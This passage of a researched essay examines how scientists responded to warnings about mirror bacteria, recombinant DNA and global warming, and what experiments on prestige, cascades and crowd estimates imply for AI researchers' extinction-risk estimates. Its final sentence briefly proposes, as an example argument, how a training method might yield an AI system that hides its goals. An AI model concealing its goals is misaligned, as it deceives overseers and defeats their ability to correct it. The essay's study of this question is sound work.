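The small number of people involved probably made the change easier. Four of the five researchers named on the 2019 project signed the warning, and the project could hardly continue without them. A few private conversations can reach most of a very small field, whereas Gates's 97 interviews reached only a tiny fraction of AI researchers. We can establish that few people were pursuing mirror bacteria and that several of them changed their minds, but we can only guess whether a field with thousands of members would have resisted the same argument.

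Researchers also had little to gain by trying to make mirror bacteria. According to the warning, useful mirror molecules can be made without them, and the main reasons for trying to create them were technical challenge and curiosity. As with the 2023 extinction statement, people with very different risk estimates could agree about what to do, because even a small risk is hard to justify for an organism of little use. Mirror ribosomes partly test this explanation, because they have a clearer medical use and the call to stop work on them has met much more resistance. But Zhu also thinks the danger from them is more remote, so we can't tell how much the benefits matter to him.

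The length and detail of the technical report may have helped too, since anyone who doubted a claim could look up the reasoning behind it. The finished report cannot explain why its authors changed their minds, because they did so before or while writing it, but the analysis that went into it could. Its effect on everyone else is harder to establish, because funders may have read all 299 pages, or they may have read only the claim that mirror life could kill everyone and trusted the two Nobel laureates who signed.

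Adamala and her colleagues also gave up an ambition they had publicly pursued, and a warning is more convincing when the people giving it sacrifice something. But their sacrifice is easy to exaggerate, because the NSF funding was due to run out before most of them were persuaded. They also recommended no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules and synthetic cells, so Glass and others could continue much of their work. Only interviews with funders and other biologists could show whether the sacrifice influenced them.

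The campaign's organisation may have mattered as much as any of this. Members of the group briefed funders before publication, and afterwards they had a dedicated non-profit to arrange meetings and keep the subject under discussion. Funders also lose little by refusing to support projects that hardly anyone is proposing. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence that they thought catastrophe was likely, or that they would have refused to fund an expensive and popular line of research.

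Papers on mirror molecules could help show what the warning changed. In 2023, Richard Payne and colleagues at the University of Sydney wrote in a review of mirror proteins that creating mirror-image life was "one of the ultimate applications" of the technology. An analyst could compare how many papers on mirror molecules were published before and after December 2024, and how often they named mirror life as a goal. If the goal disappeared while the work on molecules continued, the warning probably stopped little beyond what it was meant to stop. If the work on molecules also shrank compared with similar areas of chemistry, Zhu's and Ellington's fears would look better founded.

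## Recombinant DNA in 1974 and global warming in 1988

Nobody knows yet whether mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as feared in the 2024 warning, so we can't say whether the researchers who listened to it were right. Two older warnings can be judged against decades of evidence. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The colleagues did so, but the danger turned out to be much smaller than the group had feared. In 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told the US Senate that global warming had begun. Many colleagues objected, but later measurements supported him.

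### A pause without proof of danger

To make recombinant DNA, researchers use enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms, then join the pieces. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the DNA every time it divides.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after consulting others. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made such work much easier. Researchers at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

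In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For other animal DNA, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the recombinant DNA method, and James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick.

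Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a secret experiment could have escaped notice, but a researcher who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results. The combination of protest and compliance suggests that some researchers stopped without being persuaded the experiments were dangerous.

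Nobody surveyed molecular biologists in 1974, so we don't know how many were in that position. As with the 2023 extinction statement, people who thought the risk was small could still go along with the request, especially as the committee wanted an international meeting early the next year. Others may have waited because they feared their colleagues' disapproval or expected politicians to step in if scientists did nothing.

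About 150 scientists attended that meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where researchers would appeal against mirror life 50 years later. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes it as "contentious and grueling". Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted to end the restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg also argued against strict rules. Most participants preferred to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The organisers published this conclusion that June in *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). They wrote that most research could resume with suitable safeguards, but the most dangerous kinds would have to wait.

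The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment and required weakened bacteria for some experiments. Researchers with NIH grants now risked losing their funding if they ignored the rules, so compliance after 1976 is weaker evidence of what they believed than compliance in 1974. Compliance was also imperfect. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to be the first to clone the gene for insulin, used a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) that the NIH had not yet certified.

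### Why molecular biologists stopped worrying

The Berg committee had worried that altered *E. coli* would spread from laboratories into people. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, so many microbiologists had worked with *E. coli* that it was arguably the best-understood species in the world. But they knew much more about its genes than about how the laboratory strain, K-12, would fare in a human gut. In 1975 two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, separately reported tests in which volunteers swallowed K-12. The bacteria survived for a few days but did not settle in the gut. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics.

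That same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that a cell must remove from the gene's message before using it to make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove them. An animal gene copied straight into a bacterium would therefore often fail to work, which made accidents with random pieces of animal DNA less likely to cause harm.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH then tested one of the fears raised in the letter. They inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. In related tests, the team used viruses of bacteria that carried two joined copies of the polyoma DNA. Some of these viruses did infect mice after injection, but much less easily than polyoma itself. Critics pointed to these infections when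 the team published its results in 1979, but most molecular biologists found the experiments reassuring.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, recorded his views before and after much of this research. In August 1974 he responded to the Berg letter by calling for a wider pause than the committee had proposed. He then spent more than a year developing a strain of K-12 too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In April 1977 he wrote to the director of the NIH that he no longer thought putting foreign DNA into K-12 was dangerous. As with Bengio, his earlier statement shows that he changed his mind, but Curtiss became less worried and could point to experiments as the reason.

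Most of this evidence came too late to explain why Watson changed sides. He had turned against the restrictions by February 1975, and in 1977 he attacked them in an article called "An Imaginary Monster". That year Cohen also complained, in *Science*, that people had come to treat a precaution as evidence of danger. Cohen had signed a request for a temporary delay, so he could oppose permanent rules without contradicting himself. Berg continued to defend the pause.

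The NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979 and again in 1980, by which time most experiments with K-12 needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions. Politics probably contributed. In 1977 Congress had considered several bills to regulate the research, which gave molecular biologists a strong reason to emphasise good news. The historian Susan Wright (1986), in *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?*, argued that the experts at Falmouth and similar meetings had agreed only that an epidemic was very unlikely. Questions about other hazards, such as harm to laboratory workers, remained open, but scientists used the agreement to reassure the public about the research in general.

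Her criticism weakens the evidence that every estimate fell because of experiments. It weakens the main conclusion less, because researchers have since used recombinant DNA for half a century without the epidemics or cancers the committee feared. That record doesn't make the warning unreasonable, since the committee said the risk was unproven and asked for experiments to measure it. A person can sensibly take precautions against a risk estimated at 5% and then drop them when new evidence lowers the estimate to almost nothing.

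### What Hansen told the Senate

On 23 June 1988, during a severe heat wave and drought, Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, gave a Senate committee three conclusions. According to the transcript, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), he said that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. He attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". He also said computer simulations showed that the greenhouse effect was already making heat waves more likely.

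Hansen's well-known figure of 99% applied only to whether the warming was a real trend. In *1988* (Hansen, 2021), a draft of his memoir, he explains that the earth's average temperature typically varies by about 0.13°C from year to year around its 30-year average. By 1988 it had risen by about 0.4°C, three times that amount. He told the senators that the probability of so much warming by chance was about 1%.

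Hansen also argued that greenhouse gases were causing the warming. He said its size was about what the gases should have caused, and that the upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed. A brighter sun would tend to warm both. He gave no percentage for this conclusion in his opening statement, and he said the detailed signs were only beginning to emerge and more data were needed.

News reports blurred these distinctions. The Associated Press reported that Hansen saw only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame the warming on man-made gases. Many reports also implied that he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect, although he had said that it could not explain any specific drought. According to House testimony from May 1989, reprinted by the National Academies Press, publicity had given a false impression of what he and other climatologists believed. Some colleagues may therefore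 have been objecting to claims he never made.

Hansen had made a similar case to Congress in 1986 and 1987 but attracted little notice. Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, attributes his greater success in 1988 partly to learning how to speak to non-scientists. Popular accounts drop many of the qualifications that scientists normally include when writing for each other, so the directness that helped Hansen reach senators was likely to annoy his colleagues. Besel also credits the weather, which Hansen and the committee's staff had counted on. The American Institute of Physics history *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) reports that Hansen had suggested holding such a hearing in hot weather.

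### What his colleagues objected to

On the morning of his testimony, Hansen attended a meeting of about 30 scientists at NASA's headquarters. Ichtiaque Rasool, a chief scientist there, said that "no respectable scientist" would say that anybody had already detected man-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to. Rasool's remark shows that, before news coverage could affect anyone's reaction, at least one senior colleague regarded Hansen's position as contrary to the accepted view.

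Few climate scientists doubted that more greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet. According to AIP's history, scientists had settled by the end of the 1970s on warming as the most likely outcome, probably becoming evident around 2000. Hansen's critics mainly disputed whether anyone could yet distinguish greenhouse warming from natural variation. Temperatures had been measured for only about a century, and estimates of natural variation were poor. If it was larger than Hansen assumed, his 1% estimate was too low.

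Critics also doubted the measurements. In January 1989 a front-page New York Times story reported that temperatures in the 48 contiguous American states showed no warming trend since 1895. Other critics suspected that the global figures were too high because cities had grown around many weather stations. Hansen worked on these questions with Thomas Karl, a specialist in temperature records who had co-written the paper behind the newspaper story. They found that the United States had warmed by 0.26°C per century, about half the global rate. The 48 states cover only 1.5% of the globe, so a local difference of that size was not surprising.

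Jerome Namias, whom Hansen calls the country's most respected weather forecaster, objected to Hansen's suggestion that slow warming of the Atlantic could help bring heat and drought to the Southeast and Midwest. Namias insisted that the 1988 drought had nothing to do with the greenhouse effect, and he angrily shook his fist at a colleague who defended Hansen. Hansen later conceded that he should not have commented on the mechanism, because his model did not simulate ocean currents. But when another scientist asked him for a clarification to calm Namias, he refused, fearing that reporters would use even a small correction to discredit his main conclusions.

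In May 1989 climate scientists met in Amherst, Massachusetts, for a workshop focused on Hansen's testimony. Richard Kerr reported on the dispute for *Science* in "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". One scientist told him that in a secret ballot, most people at the meeting "would say the greenhouse warming is probably there". Another was bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kerr concluded that the critics wanted Hansen to add the qualifications that uncertain climate models required, though they did not think he was demonstrably wrong.

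Nobody held the secret ballot, so the first remark is one scientist's guess about the others. Hansen also chose which parts of Kerr's article to quote in his memoir, and they favour him. But if the guess was right, the scientists at Amherst disagreed with Hansen less about the climate than about how much evidence a scientist needs before speaking to politicians. The dispute between LeCun and Hinton over AI is different, because LeCun denies the danger itself.

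Hansen's colleagues could resent the way he spoke and still be as worried about warming as before, even though many of the objections could look like backlash.

### Did the testimony or the measurements persuade them?

The United Nations' environment and weather agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review the research for governments. Its first report came out in 1990, when the authors all had good reason to know about Hansen's testimony, yet they did not repeat his claim that scientists had detected the greenhouse effect. Their successors reached that conclusion gradually:

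| IPCC report | Conclusion about the cause of the warming |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Consistent with greenhouse predictions, but natural variation could also explain it. Clear detection is unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases are likely to have caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases are very likely to have caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century |

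The change among these scientists came as new evidence arrived. If the testimony had persuaded them, we would expect the largest change by 1990. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and threw out particles that reflect sunlight. Hansen's group predicted that the earth would cool by about half a degree, and it did, which gave colleagues more reason to trust climate models. When other researchers added pollution that reflects sunlight to their models, the geographical pattern of warming matched the measurements better. Meanwhile the earth kept getting warmer.

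IPCC reports may lag behind the views of a typical climate scientist, because many authors have to agree on the text and governments approve the summary line by line. In a 1991 Gallup poll of 400 members of two American scientific societies for meteorologists and geophysicists, about two-thirds said that human-caused warming was under way and about a tenth said that it was not. Many individuals had therefore gone further than the IPCC did in 1990, but without a matching poll from early 1988, we can't tell whether Hansen had changed their views.

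Later surveys came too late to settle this. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch put the same questions to more than 530 climate scientists in 1996 and again in 2003, according to *Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*. Their survey was a repeated cross-section that began eight years after the testimony. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman reported that 75 of 77 scientists actively publishing on climate agreed that human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures, according to Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics. The difference between two-thirds in 1991 and 97% in 2009 does not measure how much opinion changed, because the two polls asked different questions of different groups.

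The testimony may still have helped produce the evidence that persuaded people. According to AIP's history, citations on subjects such as greenhouse gases had been fairly steady in specialist journals until the mid-1980s, but after 1988 they rose "spectacularly". *Science* and *Nature* had each published perhaps one or two significant climate articles a year, and then began to publish one almost every week. Public interest made it easier to get funding and recruit students. But according to the same history, it is impossible to judge how far scientists changed their research plans because of that interest, and some would have followed the new data anyway. Hansen's testimony could have drawn his colleagues' attention first and changed their beliefs only years later, through research it had made easier to fund.

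### Do scientists understate alarming results?

Hansen argues, based on the reaction to his testimony, that scientists who warn too early face immediate criticism from the colleagues who review their papers and grant applications. He sees no penalty for warning too late, which may even earn a scientist praise for her caution. If he is right, a field's public statements will usually sound less worried than its members are.

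Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer made a similar argument in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). Oppenheimer had testified beside Hansen in 1988. The four researchers compared past predictions with what later happened and found that scientists, especially in IPCC reports, had underestimated several important changes. For example, sea level had been rising about 3 millimetres a year since the early 1990s, while the IPCC's central projections in 2001 implied about 2. They suggested that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic results than for other results because they value restraint and dispassion.

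The IPCC left possible rapid changes in the flow of melting ice sheets out of the main sea-level projections in its 2007 report because researchers did not know how to model them. That is a more ordinary explanation than fear of sounding alarmist. The effect on readers is the same either way, but better models would let researchers include what they couldn't calculate before, and might not make them less afraid of sounding alarmist.

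Brysse and her colleagues also acknowledged that scientists sometimes overpredict. In 1990 the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow as usual, but the earth warmed by less than 0.2°C per decade over the next two decades. Hansen's 1988 forecasts were also too high, by roughly 15 to 25% according to Skeptical Science's *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 2*. EDF, an environmental group, says his main scenario would have matched modern projections if it had included the cuts in ozone-destroying gases that followed the 1987 Montreal Protocol. *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), on Judith Curry's blog, objects to such corrections because estimating the gases' warming influence was part of the forecast. Even so, the excess was modest, and his central claim that warming had begun has held up. *The greenhouse effect is here*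 (2018), on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, says he was "going out on a little bit of a limb" but was right.

A list of underestimates can show that scientists lean towards caution only if its compilers chose the predictions before knowing how they turned out. Brysse and her colleagues picked several well-known cases, many of them connected. Faster warming in polar regions, for instance, can affect both ice and sea level, so two underestimates may come from one mistake. A fairer test would take every numerical prediction in the first IPCC reports and count how many erred in each direction.

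Some scientists have the opposite incentive, to sound more alarmed. AIP's history quotes a scientist who accused colleagues of stressing the worst case to win the attention of officials who control funding. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom colleagues criticised for his dealings with the press, admitted that it was hard to be both effective and honest in a 20-second television interview. Pressure to sound less alarmed can also come from outside science. In 1989 the White House budget office added a sentence to Hansen's written testimony saying that the relative contributions of people and nature were scientifically unknown. Hansen arranged for Senator Al Gore to ask him about the changes at the hearing so he could disown them.

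The recombinant DNA scientists did not understate their concern either. They publicised a danger they could not demonstrate, even though this somewhat hindered their own work. Climate scientists may still tend towards understatement, but researchers reading a warning from another field shouldn't automatically assume that the true risk is higher than the estimate.

### Conduct first in one case, evidence first in the other

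Berg's committee asked its readers to give up specific experiments for a limited time. A molecular biologist could comply without changing her risk estimate, and her colleagues would eventually see from her publications whether she had complied. Hansen's colleagues had no such experiments to give up and could carry on studying the climate whatever they thought of his testimony, so he could directly change only what they believed or were willing to say. This difference probably explains much of why molecular biologists changed their conduct before their beliefs, while climate scientists' beliefs followed the evidence.

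Evidence also came faster for recombinant DNA than for global warming. Bacteriologists could feed K-12 to volunteers and have a result within weeks, while climate scientists had to wait years for the warming to stand out from natural variation. Warnings about AI are more like Hansen's when they concern systems that nobody has built yet, but researchers can sometimes test part of the argument on existing systems, as the NIH team tested one of Berg's fears on mice.

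We can't infer from these two cases how often warnings are right or how often colleagues listen. We remember Berg's letter because scientists obeyed it, and Hansen's testimony because he turned out to be right. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, ten of which change what colleagues do, and historians write about eight of those ten but only two of the other 90. Someone who knows only the history books will think 80% of warnings change what colleagues do, when the true figure is 10%. Even if the two cases were a random sample, finding one real danger in two warnings would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

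Less famous warnings from the same period had different results. In 1983 a group of atmospheric scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", and people's views of the science soon tended to follow their views on disarmament. In 1986 a group within the German Physical Society warned of a "climate catastrophe". Most scientists quickly distanced themselves from its tone, while the phrase spread through the German press. By contrast, experts agreed on the cause of the hole in the ozone layer within about two years of British scientists announcing it in 1985.

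To estimate how often colleagues respond, a historian could collect every letter in *Science* and *Nature* between 1970 and 2000 in which researchers warned about a danger that their own field had created or discovered. One group of readers could record what the researchers asked for and how much evidence they gave, without knowing what happened next. A second group could then check whether colleagues changed their work within five years and whether the danger proved real.

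## Experiments on prestige and copying

Hansen's colleagues heard his argument and knew his standing at the same time, so we can't tell how much of their reaction was to his name. An experimenter can separate the two by giving people the same text under different names. The best tests of this kind come from peer review at journals and conferences.

### One paper under two names and none

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, describe an experiment in which a journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Those who agreed then received the manuscript under Smith's name, Inoua's name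 or no name. The paper had not appeared anywhere, so the reviewers could not look up who had written it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks for whether its data supported its conclusions. A reviewer could reasonably assume that a laureate had made careful checks that the paper doesn't mention, but she can judge for herself whether the data support a conclusion. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the observer has not examined.

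The experiment measures how much the name affected reviewers' ratings, but it doesn't show whether that effect was justified, because nobody knows how good the paper was. If it was excellent, the reviewers who trusted Smith were closer to the truth than those who saw no name. The experiment also used only one paper and two names, which differ in more than fame. Some reviewers may have marked Inoua down because his name sounded foreign to them.

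A separate comparison varied whether the invitation to review named an author, and which one. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. A famous name can therefore make people more willing to read a paper, as well as make them judge it more kindly.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested a milder kind of fame on 500 real submissions to a computer science conference. Two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. An author counted as famous after publishing at least 100 papers, three of them at earlier meetings of the same conference. Seeing a famous name multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, which would raise a 30% chance to 41%. The margin of error is wide, from almost no effect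 to a multiplier of 2.5. In the finance experiment, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2, which is plausible for someone so much better known.

The conference result may overstate the effect of names. Famous authors may write better papers, so Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for quality using the scores of reviewers who saw no names. But these reviewers often disagreed about the same paper (the correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.38), so their average score is a rough measure of quality. Adjusting for it would leave some of the real difference in quality, which would look like an effect of fame. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names favoured papers from top universities and companies.

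Other trials mostly found similar results, according to Tomkins and colleagues. Okike and colleagues sent an invented manuscript to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal, and reviewers who saw two past presidents of the surgeons' academy named as its authors were more favourable. An older trial by Rebecca Blank, a partial exception, randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to reviewers who could or could not see the authors' names, and found no significant difference for authors from top universities. Blank's result concerns the prestige of universities rather than personal fame, but it is still a reason not to expect an effect as large as Smith's everywhere.

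### How a cascade forms

People also copy colleagues who have no special standing, and in an information cascade they have good reasons to do so. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced cascades with two urns. Urn A held two light balls and one dark, and urn B held one light and two dark. The experimenters chose an urn at random without revealing which. Subjects took turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Later subjects heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the balls behind them, and correct guesses earned money.

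Suppose the first person draws a light ball. Urn A is now twice as likely as urn B, so she guesses A. The second person also draws a light ball and guesses A. The third draws a dark ball, which on its own would favour B. But he can work out that the first two probably drew light balls, so he should compare how likely each urn is to produce two light balls and then a dark one:

Urn A: 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27

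Urn B: 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27

Urn A is still twice as likely, so he guesses A despite his own draw. The fourth person hears three guesses of A, but the third person would have guessed A whatever he drew. She therefore has only the first two draws and her own to go on. She should also guess A regardless of what she draws, and so should everyone after her.

Cascades formed in 41 (73%) of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. If the first two people follow their own draws and agree, they will both be wrong one time in five. An observer who heard ten guesses of A and treated each as a separate draw would put the odds in favour of A at about 1,000 to 1, when they are really 4 to 1.

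Professionals may be less easily misled than students. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) ran a similar experiment with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and found that they were better than students at judging how much other people's choices revealed. Making that judgment outside an experiment requires knowing who copied whom, which is hard to tell from a list of signatures.

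The cascade in the urn experiment depends on people announcing only A or B. If the third person had announced a probability, he would have said 67% for urn A after drawing a dark ball and 89% after drawing a light one. The fourth person could then have worked out which ball he drew and used that evidence. Signing an open letter is a yes-or-no choice, like naming an urn, so a list of signatures could grow through a cascade more easily than a series of risk estimates. Giving reasons also helps prevent cascades, which is one advantage of a Delphi panel over a petition.

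A researcher could still copy someone's number without thinking, or repeat a claim because many papers cite it, but that would be herding, not necessarily a cascade. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, a follow-up to the urn experiment, Kariv (2004) asked subjects about their beliefs as well as their choices, because matching choices alone can't show whether people have stopped using their own information.

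### When seeing other answers helps

Experiments on group estimates usually let everyone answer alone before they see what others think. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students were in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for good estimates. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's individual estimates, and some saw neither.

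After students saw other people's answers, their own estimates became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so anyone who took the closer agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

The individual students did become more accurate on average, however, as a later reanalysis of the data confirmed. This follows from a simple identity. If we measure error by squaring the distance from the truth, then

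error of the group's average = average individual error − spread of the answers.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. The average squared error of the individual guesses is 1,500, and their spread is 1,400. If each person moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 90, 105 and 135. The average individual error falls to 450 and the spread to 350, but the error of the group's average is still 100. Two of the three people have improved, and the one who was exactly right has got worse. Some of the students' extra confidence in their own answers may therefore have been justified, even though the group's average had not become more accurate.

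Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports a larger experiment, first published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. It involved 1,360 people, who estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar. Most worked in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, then revised their answers twice. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

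In the evenly connected networks, the spread fell by 43% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. The groups improved because people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, so their answers had more influence on the final average. In the networks with a central person, the result depended on that person's first answer. The error of the average fell by 43% when that answer pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. People who saw nobody else's answers barely improved, so practice does not explain these changes.

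The conflict with the Zurich results may come partly from sample size, since Becker's simulations suggest that Lorenz and colleagues had too little data to detect an improvement of this kind. Who has influence also matters. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property in such groups. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments, including these two, and found that the effect of a central person also depends on how the first answers are distributed.

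Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and the tenth guesses 2,000. Their average is 290. If one of the ten, chosen at random, has extra influence, that person will pull the group towards the truth nine times out of ten. Centralisation can therefore help when a few people make enormous errors. But Almaatouq and colleagues find that equal influence works better when the first answers are closer together and slightly too low.

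The timing of the first answer matters too. In the experiments in Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, people answered one after another and never gave an independent answer first. Majorities were wrong more often when people could see earlier answers, because early mistakes spread.

AI researchers' risk estimates, like guesses about murders or sweets, include many low answers and a few very high ones, so the mean in the 2023 AI Impacts survey (9%) was higher than the median (5%). If every respondent saw the mean and moved towards it, the typical researcher would become more worried without learning anything new about AI. Showing them the median instead would not change the typical researcher's estimate. In the experiments with sweets, moving towards the mean usually improved guesses because the typical guess was too low,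 but we don't know whether 5% is too low.

### Public and private answers

In these experiments, people answered in private and had no reason to please anyone. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch showed that some people will give an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else in the room give it. Becker describes a later version by Deutsch and Gerard, in which people conformed less when they answered anonymously but still conformed somewhat. This suggests that they partly took the others' answers as evidence and partly wanted to avoid standing out.

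People may change an answer just because they expect others to see it. The students in Zurich gave first estimates that varied less when they knew others would see their answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the students may have felt uneasy about giving estimates far from everyone else's. This pattern appeared mainly in the questions about crime, so it could also be chance.

Some people who think about AI risk say they have adjusted their own numbers in this way. Hinton, for example, allows for less worried colleagues in his usual figure. A respondent to a 2020 survey of safety and strategy researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things he expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. He gave his real estimates anyway. But after two conversations with people he thought high numbers would put off, he had noticed that he had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities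 of transformative AI arriving within ten years.

Public estimates are harder to use when experts shade them towards their colleagues' views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's public range as 10 to 20%, although he had put his own view above 50%. A colleague who thinks the risk is 5% and averages her estimate with Hinton's would get 10% from the middle of his public range, but more than 27.5% from his own view. If she used the public range, she would also count the opinions of more sceptical colleagues twice, because Hinton has already moved towards them.

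It isn't clear that researchers generally understate their fears in public, since anonymous surveys don't reliably produce higher figures. Anonymous answers also depend on who replies and how the survey is designed. Two anonymous surveys of overlapping groups of AI safety and strategy researchers produced median risk estimates of 30% and 10%. The questions differed, and the first survey had a larger share of respondents from an institute known for its pessimism. The second offered fourteen answers below 10% and two above 90%, which may have led respondents to think a low answer was normal.

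Frank statements can also have drawbacks. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his risk estimate in September 2026, many people treated it as a communications blunder or as marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing, according to Axios. Colleagues who saw this had a reason to be vaguer in public. Listeners who suspected marketing had a reason to ignore Hubinger's inside knowledge, so his job at Anthropic may have made his warning less persuasive to them.

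### From papers and urns to catastrophes

A peer reviewer has usually never seen the paper before, whereas many AI researchers have already formed an opinion about extinction. The conference experiment suggests that a name has more influence on people who are still making up their minds. Reviewers who could not see names submitted their scores, then learned who the authors were and could change their scores during discussion. They changed 41 of nearly 1,000 scores, compared with 32 changes among reviewers who had known the names all along, a difference that chance could easily produce. These totals cover all papers, so they could hide a small gain for famous authors.

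AI researchers also hear from famous people on both sides. Those who know that Hinton is alarmed probably also know that LeCun is not, whereas the reviewers of the finance paper were not given an opposing opinion from another laureate. If researchers give the two men equal weight, the effects of their prestige may largely cancel out. Prestige could have more effect on how researchers judge a narrow technical warning that only one famous person has commented on.

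The improvement in Becker's evenly connected networks depended on accurate people sticking to their estimates. Most people guess quantities often enough to have some idea of whether they are good at it. Nobody has had such practice with human extinction, so people who stick to their estimates of it, as both sides largely did in the 2022 forecasting tournament, may just be stubborn. Without feedback, there is much less reason to expect AI researchers to become more accurate as a group by seeing each other's estimates.

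The stakes could make a researcher more or less likely to adopt a famous colleague's risk estimate. A reviewer who is too kind to a laureate loses nothing, but an AI researcher who accepts a high estimate may have to ask whether she should leave her job, which gives her a reason to resist it. On the other hand, her answer to an anonymous survey has no consequences for her, so she might copy the colleague's estimate there and carry on working as before. Based on the peer-review experiments, a famous name probably gets a warning read and leads people new to the question to judge it more favorably, but the experiments can't be used to predict how many points the name would add to a risk estimate.

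### An experiment on AI researchers

The missing experiment would randomly vary the name on a warning and measure AI researchers' risk estimates. A commenter on Gates and Burns's study of introductory texts proposed something similar, but famous essays are a poor choice because many researchers have already read them. It would be better to use Smith and Inoua's method and have a well-known researcher and an unknown one write a new argument together, such as one about how a particular training method might produce a system that hides its goals. The organisers could then put either name on it without lying.

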